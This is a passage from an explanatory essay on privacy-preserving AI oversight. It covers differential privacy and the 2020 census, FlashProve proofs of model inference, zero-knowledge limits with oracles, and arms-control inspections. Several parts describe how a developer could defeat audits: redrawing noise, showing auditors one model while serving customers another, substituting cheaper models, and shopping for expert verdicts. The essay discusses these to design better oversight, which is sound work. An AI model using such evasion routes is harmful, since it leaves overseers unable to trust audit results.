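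The remaining dispute is whether secrecy is the obstacle to oversight. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the terms fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Optimists about privacy-enhancing technologies could attribute the shortfall to fear of leaks, while sceptics could attribute it to fear of what the assessors would find. To learn which explanation is right, an overseer would have to offer a developer a check that disclosed only the result and see whether the developer accepted.

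## How much accuracy differential privacy costs

A check that discloses only its result can still reveal too much, because people draw conclusions from results. Differential privacy limits those conclusions by making the result slightly wrong. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork traces the technique to the problem of publishing accurate statistics about a group without exposing its members. That problem remains even after people have settled who may see the data and what they may do with it.

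### The definition and the noise

Suppose a program M takes a dataset and returns an answer that is partly random. Take any two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers and whichever dataset has the extra record,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. When epsilon is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including one person's record can make any answer at most about 10.5% more likely. This limit holds whatever else the reader of the answer already knows. If epsilon were zero, the answer could not depend on the data at all.

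The Laplace mechanism is the usual way to meet this definition for a numerical answer. The data holder works out the sensitivity, which is the most that one record could change the true answer. For a count the sensitivity is 1, since one person adds at most 1. The holder then adds random noise drawn from the Laplace distribution, whose curve has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The curve's height at a distance x from the peak is proportional to e^(−x/b), where b is the sensitivity divided by epsilon. Changing one record shifts the curve of possible noisy answers by at most the sensitivity, so its height at any point changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The standard deviation of the noise is b times the square root of 2.

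For example, a developer might set epsilon to 0.1 and publish the number of conversations last month in which its chatbot gave dangerous advice. Then b is 10 and the standard deviation is about 14. In 19 cases out of 20, the noise changes the count by less than 30. If the true count is 10,000, the published figure will probably lie between 9,970 and 10,030, which is accurate enough for almost any purpose. If the true count is 40, the published figure could be as low as 10 or as high as 70.

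More questions require more noise. If an overseer could ask the same question a hundred times and get fresh noise each time, averaging the answers would cut the error from 14 to 1.4 and undo most of the protection. The composition rule accounts for this by adding the epsilons of all answers about the same data. The epsilons add because the probabilities of independent draws multiply, so the factors of e^ε multiply too, which adds their exponents.

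If an overseer splits a total privacy budget of 0.1 equally across ten counts, each count gets an epsilon of 0.01 and noise with a standard deviation of about 141. A count of 10,000 is still usable with that much noise, but a count of 40 is useless, because the published figure would be negative about a third of the time.

Less noise is sometimes enough. If the ten questions concern ten separate groups, such as users in different countries, each record affects only one answer, so every question can use the full privacy budget. Accepting a slightly weaker guarantee, with a tiny chance of failure, lets the noise grow roughly with the square root of the number of questions, which helps when there are thousands of them. But extra answers about the same people always require either more noise or weaker privacy.

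### Why other methods face the same limit

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that this loss of accuracy is not specific to one method. They considered a database that holds one secret yes-or-no fact about each of n people. An attacker repeatedly picks a random group of these people and asks how many have a "yes". Each answer gives an approximate equation about the members of that group. If the errors are much smaller than the square root of n, the attacker can work out almost everyone's secret with not many more than n questions. For 10,000 people the square root is 100, so a long series of answers each within a few people of the truth would reveal nearly the whole database.

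It makes no difference whether the data holder produces the errors by rounding, random noise or some other method. Researchers later called this result the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery, according to the privacy blog *Ted is writing things*, which points out that it applies even to totals that don't look revealing.

Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, gives an example with only four businesses. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To avoid revealing how many people any of them employs, a statistics agency publishes only totals that combine two businesses. With invented numbers, these might be:

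| Published total | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both businesses in North Bend | 26 |
| Both businesses in South Bend | 24 |
| Both breweries | 34 |
| Both bottling companies | 16 |
| The two publicly owned businesses (North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler) | 30 |

The four businesses employ 50 people in total, so the two that are not publicly owned employ 20. Adding the North Bend total to the brewery total gives 60, which counts North Bend's brewery twice and the two businesses that are not publicly owned once each. Subtracting 20 leaves 40, so North Bend's brewery employs half of that, or 20 people. The other three figures follow, so anyone can calculate how many people each company employs, even though the agency never published a figure for a single company.

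### Choosing a point on the curve

Since more accuracy means less privacy, somebody has to decide how much of each to have. Abowd and Schmutte (2018), in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, treat this as an ordinary economic problem, in which an agency spends privacy to produce accuracy. The best available algorithm determines the trade-off curve, and society has to choose a point on it. For a single count with Laplace noise, the curve includes these points:

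| Epsilon | Largest factor by which one record can change the probability of an answer | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 141 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 14 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.14 |

Raising epsilon from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the standard deviation of the noise by about 7, while raising it from 1 to 2 uses ten times as much of the privacy budget and reduces the standard deviation by only 0.7. Abowd and Schmutte argue that an agency should stop raising epsilon when a little more accuracy is worth as much to society as the privacy lost. A market can't find this point, because everybody uses the same statistics and the same epsilon covers everyone in the data. The agency has to estimate how much people value accuracy and privacy, and there is little evidence about this.

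### The 2020 US census

The largest test of this approach was the 2020 census. American states use census figures to draw electoral districts, and the law forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that identifies a respondent. From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau protected people mainly by swapping the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere, at a rate it kept secret. In 2020 it switched to a differentially private system called TopDown, which adds noise to the tables and then adjusts them so that no count is negative and the figures for small areas add up to those for larger ones. The Bureau left the states' total populations exact, so the noise did not affect how many seats each state received in Congress.

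The Bureau committee that chose epsilon consisted entirely of senior career executives, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *New DAS Phase*. In response to data users' criticism of a trial version with epsilon at 12.2, the committee raised it to 19.61, of which 17.14 was for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing (U.S. Census Bureau, *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results*, 2021). At 19.61, e^ε is about 330 million. This is a worst-case limit for all the redistricting tables together, and a real attacker might fall far short of it, but as a formal guarantee to an individual it is very weak.

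Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, measured how the noise affected small areas by comparing trial versions of the 2010 data with the figures originally published. The average voting precinct was off by 18 people, or about 1%, with epsilon at 12.2, and by 33 people with epsilon at 4.5. Racially mixed precincts tended to lose people and racially uniform ones to gain them. Kenny and colleagues trace this largely to adjustments made after adding the noise, which favoured accuracy for the largest racial group in an area.

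These errors matter because American courts expect districts to have nearly equal populations. Kenny and colleagues simulated 10,000 maps of Pennsylvania's congressional districts in which the districts' populations were equal to within 0.1% according to the trial data. When they checked the maps against the original figures, 9,915 broke that limit. They also simulated school board districts in East Ramapo, New York. For 58% of the plans that really had two districts with mostly Black or Hispanic voters, the trial data showed fewer than two such districts.

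With the final epsilon, the largest error in the congressional districts that Kenny and colleagues studied fell from about 2,160 people to about 320. The bias in precincts fell by about half, but the researchers doubted that any increase in epsilon would remove it, because the Bureau had designed the adjustments around other geographical units.

But the fair comparison is with swapping, which also introduced errors. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*. They could estimate the error relative to the confidential records because the Bureau had released the noisy figures from before the adjustments and published how it generated the noise. They found that TopDown was about as accurate as swapping, and the errors from both were generally no greater than those from other sources, such as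 undercounting. In places with few people, both could be substantially wrong.

### The attack on the 2010 data

The Bureau told critics of the noise that the old method no longer protected anyone. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, put the theory of Dinur and Nissim into practice. The 2010 census produced more than 150 billion statistics in 180 sets of tables. From only 34 of these sets, the researchers reconstructed individual records with each person's census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could confirm from published data alone that every reconstructed record was correct, at least with ages grouped into ranges.

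Reconstructed records have no names, and the Bureau had already swapped some households, so the researchers also tested whether an attacker could learn about particular people. Within the perfectly reconstructed blocks, they looked at 3.4 million people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination on their block. An attacker could infer with 95% accuracy how these people had answered, whereas guessing the most common combination would always have been wrong.

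Muralidhar (2022) objected to an earlier version of this work in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each would attach different identities to the records. The later paper answers this objection well for the 97 million, but much less completely for the other two-thirds of the population. Kenny and colleagues (2021) questioned whether the census collects anything sensitive enough to justify the loss of accuracy, since it does not ask about income or citizenship.

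Abowd and colleagues also tested stronger swapping and suppression (withholding figures). They concluded that both would have either failed to protect people or damaged the redistricting data too badly. Many of them had worked for the Bureau, so they were not neutral, but the independent finding that TopDown was about as accurate as swapping supports an important part of their case. The Bureau got better protection against reconstruction without losing much accuracy overall.

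### From the courts to a ban

No court has settled whether the noise was lawful. Alabama, one of its congressmen and two voters sued in March 2021, arguing that the Bureau would give the state deliberately skewed data. In *Alabama v. United States Department of Commerce* (2021), three judges in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama refused to stop the Bureau. They reasoned that the plaintiffs could not yet show harm from figures nobody had seen, and had waited more than two years after the Bureau adopted its plan to sue.

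A later suit from Florida, *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, challenged both the noise and the Bureau's method for filling in missing residents of places such as student housing. A court dismissed the suit as too late in February 2026 and dismissed a revised complaint in July. The plaintiffs appealed to the Supreme Court, but the Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* describes the remaining dispute as about missing residents and deadlines, not the noise.

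The government changed course without a ruling. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned noise and swapping from all new statistics by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must now use coarsening, such as rounding or grouping, and may suppress figures only as a last resort. In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Census Bureau explains that noise had made people worry that the statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. It also accepts that the permitted methods can reduce the detail it publishes, especially for small areas and groups.

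Dwork and her co-signers expect less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both, and attribute the order to politics. The Bureau's leaders were more diplomatic when they answered statisticians' questions in Boston that August, but Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that the trade-off remained unavoidable. A small town that would have received a slightly wrong figure may now receive a vague one or none. This loss of information is harder to measure than the noise added by differential privacy, because anyone who knows epsilon and the algorithm can calculate how much noise to expect.

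### Many records or one secret

In AI oversight, the people most like census respondents are a chatbot's users and those whose personal information is in the training data. Differential privacy suits questions about them when the overseer wants a total. An auditor could ask how many of 20 million conversations contained medical advice, or how many documents in a training set included a home address. The answer would be within about 30 of the true count and would reveal almost nothing about any one record. A count would not have satisfied the news organisations suing OpenAI, because they wanted to read the conversations.

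Unfortunately, the events that worry overseers most are often rare. Suppose a regulator allows at most 50 dangerous answers a month and a developer's chatbot gives 60. With epsilon at 0.1, the noise would bring the published figure down to 50 or less about 18% of the time. If the developer had to split the same budget among ten questions, this would happen about 45% of the time, so the published figure would be little better than a coin toss at revealing the breach.

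The two sides also have to agree on what counts as a record. The calculations so far protect one conversation. If one person might have had 50 of the conversations in the count, protecting that person requires 50 times as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 700. That much noise is tolerable for a count in the millions but not for a count of a few hundred dangerous answers.

Differential privacy is much less suited to facts about the developer itself. The three developers who added up their computing power had figures between 0 and 99, so changing one figure could change the total by as much as 99. The true total was 25, but with epsilon at 0.1, the noise would have a standard deviation of 1,400. Even with epsilon at 10, which gives hardly any protection, the standard deviation would be 14. If 10,000 companies with similar figures took part, an error of 1,400 would be less than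 2% of the total, but only a handful of developers train the most advanced models.

A single developer's total is the extreme case because the answer is the dataset's only record. Noise that made a developer with 5 units look much like one with 95 would hide the secret, but the overseer couldn't tell them apart either. Without noise, the exact answer might let a rival infer other strategic facts.

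The same is true of a model's capability, although noise can still hide how the model did on individual questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, an evaluator could add noise with a standard deviation of 14 to the score before releasing it. The released score would then reveal little about whether the model answered any particular question correctly, and would usually be off by only a percentage point or two. Hiding the model's overall ability would take enough noise to make a score of 900 hard to tell from a score of 100, which would make the test useless.

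A large dataset can also contain secrets that differential privacy does not protect. Kenny and colleagues found in 2021 that they could predict voters' race from names and addresses about as well with the noisy census data as with the original. This did not break the guarantee, because the predictions came from general patterns that hardly depend on any one person's answers. A developer's trade secrets are often patterns of this kind. If a developer wants to hide what share of its training data is computer code, a differentially private measurement of that share will protect the individual files but reveal the share to a competitor almost exactly.

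Differential privacy improves the trade-off for logs and training data but doesn't remove it. It gives both sides a common measure of how much privacy each answer gives up, which they wouldn't have if the developer only deleted names or withheld small numbers.

They would still have to agree on epsilon, and the census shows how much can depend on who chooses it. A developer that set epsilon for its own logs could make the answers as noisy as it liked. Facebook has already released data to researchers with noise that it added itself. A developer might also cheat by redrawing the noise until the published count looked good. The Census Bureau had no obvious reason to do this, but a company under inspection might. An overseer would therefore need some control over the random numbers, or proof that the developer had drawn them only once.

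## What can be proved about a hidden model

A developer can prove that it drew its noise only once, even though nobody else can see that work. Similar cryptography can show that a reply came from a particular secret model. Someone who queries a model over the internet normally can't tell which model answered, because the provider may have substituted a cheaper one or an intruder may have altered the text. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, an open-source prototype that lets a provider prove which model produced a reply without revealing the model's weights.

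Anthropic and its academic partners tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. Anyone can download Maverick, but the method would work the same way on a model its developer kept secret.

### From the weights to a checked answer

The developer first commits to the weights by encoding them and publishing a fingerprint that fits only those weights. For Maverick, this takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Anyone who wants to check replies downloads a file of about 6 MB once.

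The developer then runs the model and sends the reply. Afterwards, on separate machines, it repeats the calculation and records the stages, which are mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. Maverick handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some of its layers contain 128 specialised "experts", and each token uses only one of these plus another expert that all tokens share, so about 17 billion of the 400 billion weights are used for each token. FlashProve records only the active part, as 孙 (2026) explains in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, an account of the technical report. It must also prove that the model picked the right expert, because otherwise a developer could send every token to a poor one.

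Next, the developer turns the record into a proof. In proof systems of this type, the developer encodes the record so that a single false step would cause faults across a large part of the encoded version. The developer then commits to the encoded version, and a hash function, the kind of function that produces fingerprints, selects positions to inspect in a way the developer can't predict. If a false record caused faults at half of all positions, each inspection would have an even chance of missing them, and the chance that 128 inspections would all miss them is 1 in 2^128, a 39-digit number. FlashProve is designed for security of about this strength. Random masking prevents the inspected values from revealing anything about the weights.

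Finally, the overseer checks the proof against the commitment, the request and the reply. A proof is about 19 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor.

It may seem odd that anyone can check a huge calculation without repeating it. A simpler case shows how this is possible. Suppose a developer multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, and reports the result as C. Repeating the work in the usual way takes 125 billion multiplications. The overseer can instead pick a column r of 5,000 random numbers and test whether

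A(Br) = Cr

This takes only 75 million multiplications. If C contains an error and the overseer picks each number in r at random from a million possibilities, the chance that the two sides still match is at most one in a million. FlashProve addresses a harder problem, because the overseer must not see the weights, but it also relies on random checks instead of repeating the computation.

### Speed, cost and other limits

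On one H100, an Nvidia processor made for AI, FlashProve proved 24 requests, each with a 1,024-token window, in about 223 seconds, or about 110 tokens a second. But in the main test, each proof checked only one output token, the first after the prompt, and established that the committed model gave this token its highest score. When the researchers checked every token of the reply, the proofs took no measurable extra time. 孙 reports a speed of about 39 tokens a second, counting only the reply tokens.

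*Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, filled 93.6 GB and took another 17.7 hours to check. That system ran on a much weaker machine, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement, though there clearly was one. A speaker in *AViD Workshop 2026* said that several research groups had spent the previous two years narrowing the gap between proving and running a model.

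FlashProve still used about 72 times as much processor time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The figure of 72 compares proving with prefill, the stage in which a model reads its prompt. Writing a reply takes more processor time per token than reading a prompt, so the ratio would probably be lower for requests with long replies.

A developer could reduce the computation needed by proving only a sample of its responses. Suppose it secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of requests. If an overseer later picks 500 requests at random and demands proofs, the chance that none of them went to the cheaper model is less than 1 in 100. One H100 could produce the 500 proofs in under 80 minutes. The overseer would have to pick from ordinary customers' requests, because the developer could use the promised model for any requests it knew came from an auditor.

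Other methods need less computation but give weaker guarantees. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes one, based on secure multiparty computation, that was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on a model with 7 billion weights. Secure enclaves need even less computation, but they require trust in the hardware.

For some kinds of oversight, the other limits are more restrictive than the cost. FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens at a time, or roughly 750 English words, while an AI agent working on a software project may produce hundreds of times as much text. The proof also comes after the reply, so a user may act on malicious text before anyone detects it, and a secret leaked in a reply can't be made secret again.

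FlashProve works on a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, whereas providers usually run models with rounded decimals. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the two versions may choose differently, so a reply the provider produced honestly could fail the check. FlashProve hides the model's weights but not its architecture, which leading developers often treat as a trade secret.

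The software may contain mistakes too. Anthropic's model Claude helped to build the system, and because its choices can be hard to audit, the researchers wrote the main security guarantees as proofs that a computer can check. But Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code all match, so somebody still has to compare them by hand. The program that produces the system's proofs has not been formally verified. A mistake in it could not make a sound checking program accept a false statement, but it could put secret information into a proof, so the developer bears most of the risk.

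*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) explains that FlashProve relies on hash functions. Proof systems of this kind don't need secret starting numbers, so the sceptics' worry that somebody could keep those numbers and forge proofs doesn't apply. Anthropic also expects such systems to withstand quantum computers.

### What the proved statement leaves out

A valid proof shows that the weights behind a given commitment produce a given output from a given input. This is useful, but much narrower than most of what an overseer wants to know.

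A proof about one model implies nothing about other models. Anthropic suggests that proofs could help enforce limits on the pace of AI development, because a company could show that its processors had been answering requests and not training a stronger model. 孙 points out that the proofs would show only that the company had answered the requests, and that it could train another model at the same time. To rule this out, a regulator would need a complete list of the company's processors and an account of what each one had done.

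A proof also doesn't show that the committed model is the one in use elsewhere. A developer could commit to a cautious model, prove its answers to an auditor, and give customers a different model. Customers could detect this if their own replies came with proofs tied to the same commitment. The public registry of audited models that Bluemke and colleagues proposed could work this way. Even then, the proofs would show only that customers are using the model the auditor tested. They would still be valid if the developer had committed to a small model and called it its flagship.

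An evaluation needs many answers from a model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how to package proofs of a hidden model's outputs on a whole test into a certificate that outsiders can check. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no back-and-forth between the two sides, and FlashProve produces proofs of this kind. At FlashProve's speeds, one H100 would take about 2.6 hours to prove the answers to a multiple-choice test of 1,000 short questions. The 1,000 proofs would fill about 19 GB, and an overseer could check them one after another in less than five hours.

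The certificate would be equally valid if the questions were too easy. It would also leave half of the mutual privacy problem unsolved, because the developer has to see the questions to run the model on them. The overseer can at least insist on the commitment before revealing the questions, so that the developer can't adjust the model after seeing them.

A proof also does not show that a model or its work is safe. Anthropic gives the example of a developer proving that a model spent at least a million tokens examining a software change and found no vulnerability. One H100 could prove this in about two and a half hours. But with a limit of 1,024 tokens per request, the million tokens would be split into nearly a thousand separate attempts, each too short for a long chain of reasoning. The prompts might also have been poor, or the model too weak to find a vulnerability. Such a proof is still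 better than the developer's word, as long as people don't treat it as proof of safety.

### Audits of training data

Questions about training data need a different kind of proof. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* cites ZkAudit, a 2024 system in which a developer commits to its private dataset and model weights, then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can then choose a program to run on the hidden data, such as a search for a copyrighted image, and receive the result with a proof that it is correct.

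A commitment to a dataset has little value without a proof of training, because a developer could commit to a clean dataset and train on another. The proof rules this out for one training run by linking the dataset to the weights. It doesn't show whether the developer had permission to use the data, and a search for exact copies would miss a book that the developer had paraphrased.

The ZkAudit paper demonstrates the system on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are tiny compared with leading language models. Training also takes far more computation than answering a request. If proving a training run carried the same 72-fold overhead as FlashProve, a run that cost $50 million would cost $3.6 billion to prove. Developers would probably have to prove randomly chosen parts of the run instead.

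The audit system OATH (2025) certifies that a model's decisions meet a fairness standard while keeping the model and users' data private. For instance, an overseer of a bank's lending model could learn, without seeing any applications, that approval rates for two groups differed by no more than an agreed amount.

Both systems deal with audits that people can write out in full as an ordinary computer program. But many important oversight questions require an expert's judgement or a laboratory experiment.

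### When the check depends on an outside source

In October 2026 the cryptographers Alessandro Chiesa, Ziyi Guan and Burcu Yıldız proved that zero-knowledge verification is impossible in general for checks that rely on an outside source, which they call an oracle. The prover and the verifier can put questions to the oracle, but they have no formula for working out its answers.

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız build their proof around a table of random bits, which they compare to tests of secret molecules. Suppose a company claims to have a molecule that passes three laboratory tests. There are eight possible molecules, and the laboratory reports 0 for a pass and 1 for a fail. With invented results, the table might be:

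| Molecule | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No row has three zeros, so the company's claim is false. If every entry were set by a coin toss, each row would have a 1 in 8 chance of being all zeros, so the chance that none of the eight rows is all zeros would be (7/8)^8, or about 34%.

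Suppose the company cheats by picking molecule 101 at random and running the software that an honest company would use to prove its claim. Whenever the software queries the laboratory about 101, the company intercepts the query and answers 0. The software therefore sends the overseer exactly the messages it would send if 101 had passed all three tests.

In a second world, molecule 101 really does pass and every other row is the same. A reliable overseer has to accept the claim in the second world and reject it in the first. The company's messages are identical in both, so the overseer can tell the worlds apart only by asking the laboratory about 101. But to do that, the overseer has to know which molecule to ask about, which is the company's secret.

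With only eight molecules, the overseer could request all 24 results and find the secret without any help. With 100 tests and a 100-bit label for each molecule, there would be 2^100 molecules, or about 10^30, too many for anyone to find a passing one by searching. The company would need only 100 results to confirm that its own molecule passes. If the overseer then asked about the right molecule, it could only have learned which one that was from the company's proof, so the proof would have revealed the secret.

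The theorem holds even under a weaker standard of secrecy, where the overseer may learn part of the secret as long as it can't recover all of it. It also holds if both sides can spend much longer on the proof than the check would take.

Adding a second AI system does not help either. In debate, a proposed method of supervising AI, two systems argue opposite sides of a claim before a judge. If both know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only one knows it, the argument about the overseer in the table applies to the other system and the judge together.

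The theorem shows that no method works for every check that uses an outside source, but it leaves open proofs for particular computations. The check on which every method fails uses independent, random answers, whereas real laboratory results have patterns. Many questions can also go to an outside source without exposing anything. For example, if a regulator publishes a complete list of banned substances, a company can prove in zero knowledge that its secret ingredient isn't on the list. Because the overseer already has all the outside answers, the company only has to prove an ordinary computation.

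In AI oversight, the theorem's relevance therefore depends on what the expert has to look at. If an overseer wants biologists to judge a hidden model's replies to test questions, the biologists can read the replies openly, because only the weights are secret. The theorem becomes relevant when the material to be judged is itself secret, such as users' private conversations. To confirm an expert's verdict on a conversation, an overseer might have to see the conversation and then show it to the expert.

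### Signed answers

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız also offer a way around their theorem. The overseer had to question the laboratory because it could not otherwise know that the results were real. If the laboratory digitally signs each result, anyone with its public key can confirm that the result is genuine without asking the laboratory again.

In the world where molecule 101 passes, the company sends it to the laboratory and receives three signed statements, each giving the molecule, the test and the result. Showing these to the overseer would reveal the molecule, so the company keeps them and proves in zero knowledge that it holds validly signed statements from this laboratory that the same molecule passed all three tests. Checking signatures is an ordinary computation, so the established methods apply. The overseer learns that a passing molecule exists but not which one. In the first world,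 the company would have to forge a signature to produce this proof.

The construction works for every check of this kind, and the overseer's part takes little time. The construction's only other assumption is a standard one about hash functions.

But it requires trust in whoever signs. The laboratory sees the molecule, so the company has to trust it with the secret. The overseer has to trust it to sign only genuine results and to guard its signing key. If the company bribed the laboratory to sign three false passes, the company could produce a valid proof of a false claim. If the outside source is a database or another AI model, a secure enclave could do the signing, but both sides would then depend on the enclave's hardware.

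This seems to bring back the trusted third party, although with a smaller job. Suppose a developer wanted to show that its chatbot had kept to a limit of 50 dangerous answers a month. It could commit to its conversation logs and have an independent expert read each conversation in a suspicious batch and sign a verdict on it. The developer could then prove that no more than 50 of the verdicts were "dangerous". The expert would not need to deal with the regulator, and several regulators could check the same proof years later. The developer could divide the conversations among several experts so that none saw everything, or have two experts sign each verdict so that bribing one would not be enough.

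The signatures would not show that the logs were complete or that the developer had sent the right conversations to the experts. The construction also assumes a source that always gives the same answer to the same question, but people change their minds. Unless the experts kept a record of what they had already judged, a developer that disliked a verdict could resubmit the conversation and keep the verdict it preferred.

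## What a true answer gives away by itself

Even an accurate verdict can harm a developer by revealing something it wants to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof reveals only what Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) call the validity of a claim, but that may itself be the secret. For example, if a state wants to hide that its AI programme has stalled, a proof that it trained no large model last year reveals this.

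Small disclosures also add up. Suppose a developer used 389 units of computing power last year, and an overseer knows only that the figure is a whole number from 0 to 1,023. The overseer may ask only yes-or-no questions, and each answer comes with a flawless proof. The overseer first asks whether the total was at least 512. The answer is no, which leaves 0 to 511. The overseer then asks whether it was at least 256, and then whether it was at least 384. Both answers are yes, which leaves 384 to 511.

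Each answer halves the range, so ten answers shrink it by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. The overseer then knows that the figure is 389, even though the proofs themselves leaked nothing. The same ten questions would narrow any rival's total to 1/1,024 of its possible range.

The more surprising an answer is, the more it reveals. An answer that people thought only 10% likely gives away more information than three of the halvings above. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). This is only a yes-or-no fact about a round number, but outsiders had assumed the models took far more operations, so it corrected their estimates of what the best models cost to train.

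### A weakness without a name

An announcement the next day showed how much people can read into a statement with almost no detail. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said jointly that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. The announcement used no privacy-enhancing technology, but like a zero-knowledge proof, it gave the public a claim without the evidence behind it.

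The public had some reason to believe the claim. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), the US National Security Agency had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use.

Readers could then narrow down which algorithms were affected. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, so a software update that kept the same algorithms would not remove them. They also said the weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, and recommended switching to them. That points towards the older methods that those standards replace. Both companies had brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027,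 which gives some idea of how urgent they think the switch is.

The most valuable information for another research group may be that there are weaknesses to find. Two companies found some separately, which suggests that other laboratories with similar models could too. The companies also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries. Those dates could help a rival work out which generation of model was strong enough to find the weaknesses.

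Traders had less success interpreting the news. Bitcoin signs transactions using elliptic curves, one of the older kinds of mathematics, and the companies did not say whether the weaknesses affect it. Its price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 around the announcement and lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). A brief move of about 3% is weak evidence that the market learned anything, but people did trade on a statement that named no algorithm.

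A zero-knowledge proof of the same claim would have hidden the methods just as well. It would also have removed any remaining doubt about the claim, which would have made the disclosed fact more useful to a rival.

### Inspections that expose weaknesses

States faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom agree to limit weapons when doing so would save both sides money. A state could address fears of secret cheating by letting in enough inspectors to show that it was complying. But inspectors who can see cheating may also see the state's weaknesses, and the inspecting state may then prefer to exploit them.

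A workable agreement therefore needs monitoring good enough to deter cheating but not so revealing that it invites an attack. Coe and Vaynman express the first requirement as an inequality. Ignoring their discount for future gains, the monitored state can be persuaded to comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not succeeded. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for complying, G is how much more a cheating state would gain from having the new weapon than from being caught, and k is the cost of trying.

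With invented values of 0.1 for λ, 20 for S, 100 for G and 1 for k, the right side is 9 and the left side is 2 + 18τ, so monitoring must catch at least 39% of attempts. If any inspection that catches more than 30% would also reveal enough about the state's defences to make attacking it worthwhile, no level of inspection would satisfy both parties. If a better instrument hid the defences and raised that limit to 60%, any detection rate between 39% and 60% would work.

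This supports the optimists, because a narrower question can increase how much monitoring a state will accept without making cheating harder to detect. In the model, some agreement is always possible if monitoring gives the inspecting state no military advantage, however tempting it is to cheat.

Iraq faced this kind of problem in the 1990s. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that both concealed the programmes and guarded him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq might have accepted an instrument that could report only whether a palace contained banned weapons, and nothing about its guards or layout.

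Others have explained Iraq's behaviour as an attempt to keep Iran guessing about its weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject this, citing research that found no evidence for it. But if it had been true, no instrument would have helped, because Iraq would have been trying to hide the answer to the inspectors' question.

Britain faced something closer to this second kind of problem between the world wars. France wanted inspections to enforce limits on land and air forces. The Admiralty objected that Britain's stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Inspectors wanted to check those same stocks, so a true answer would have revealed the weakness and given France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

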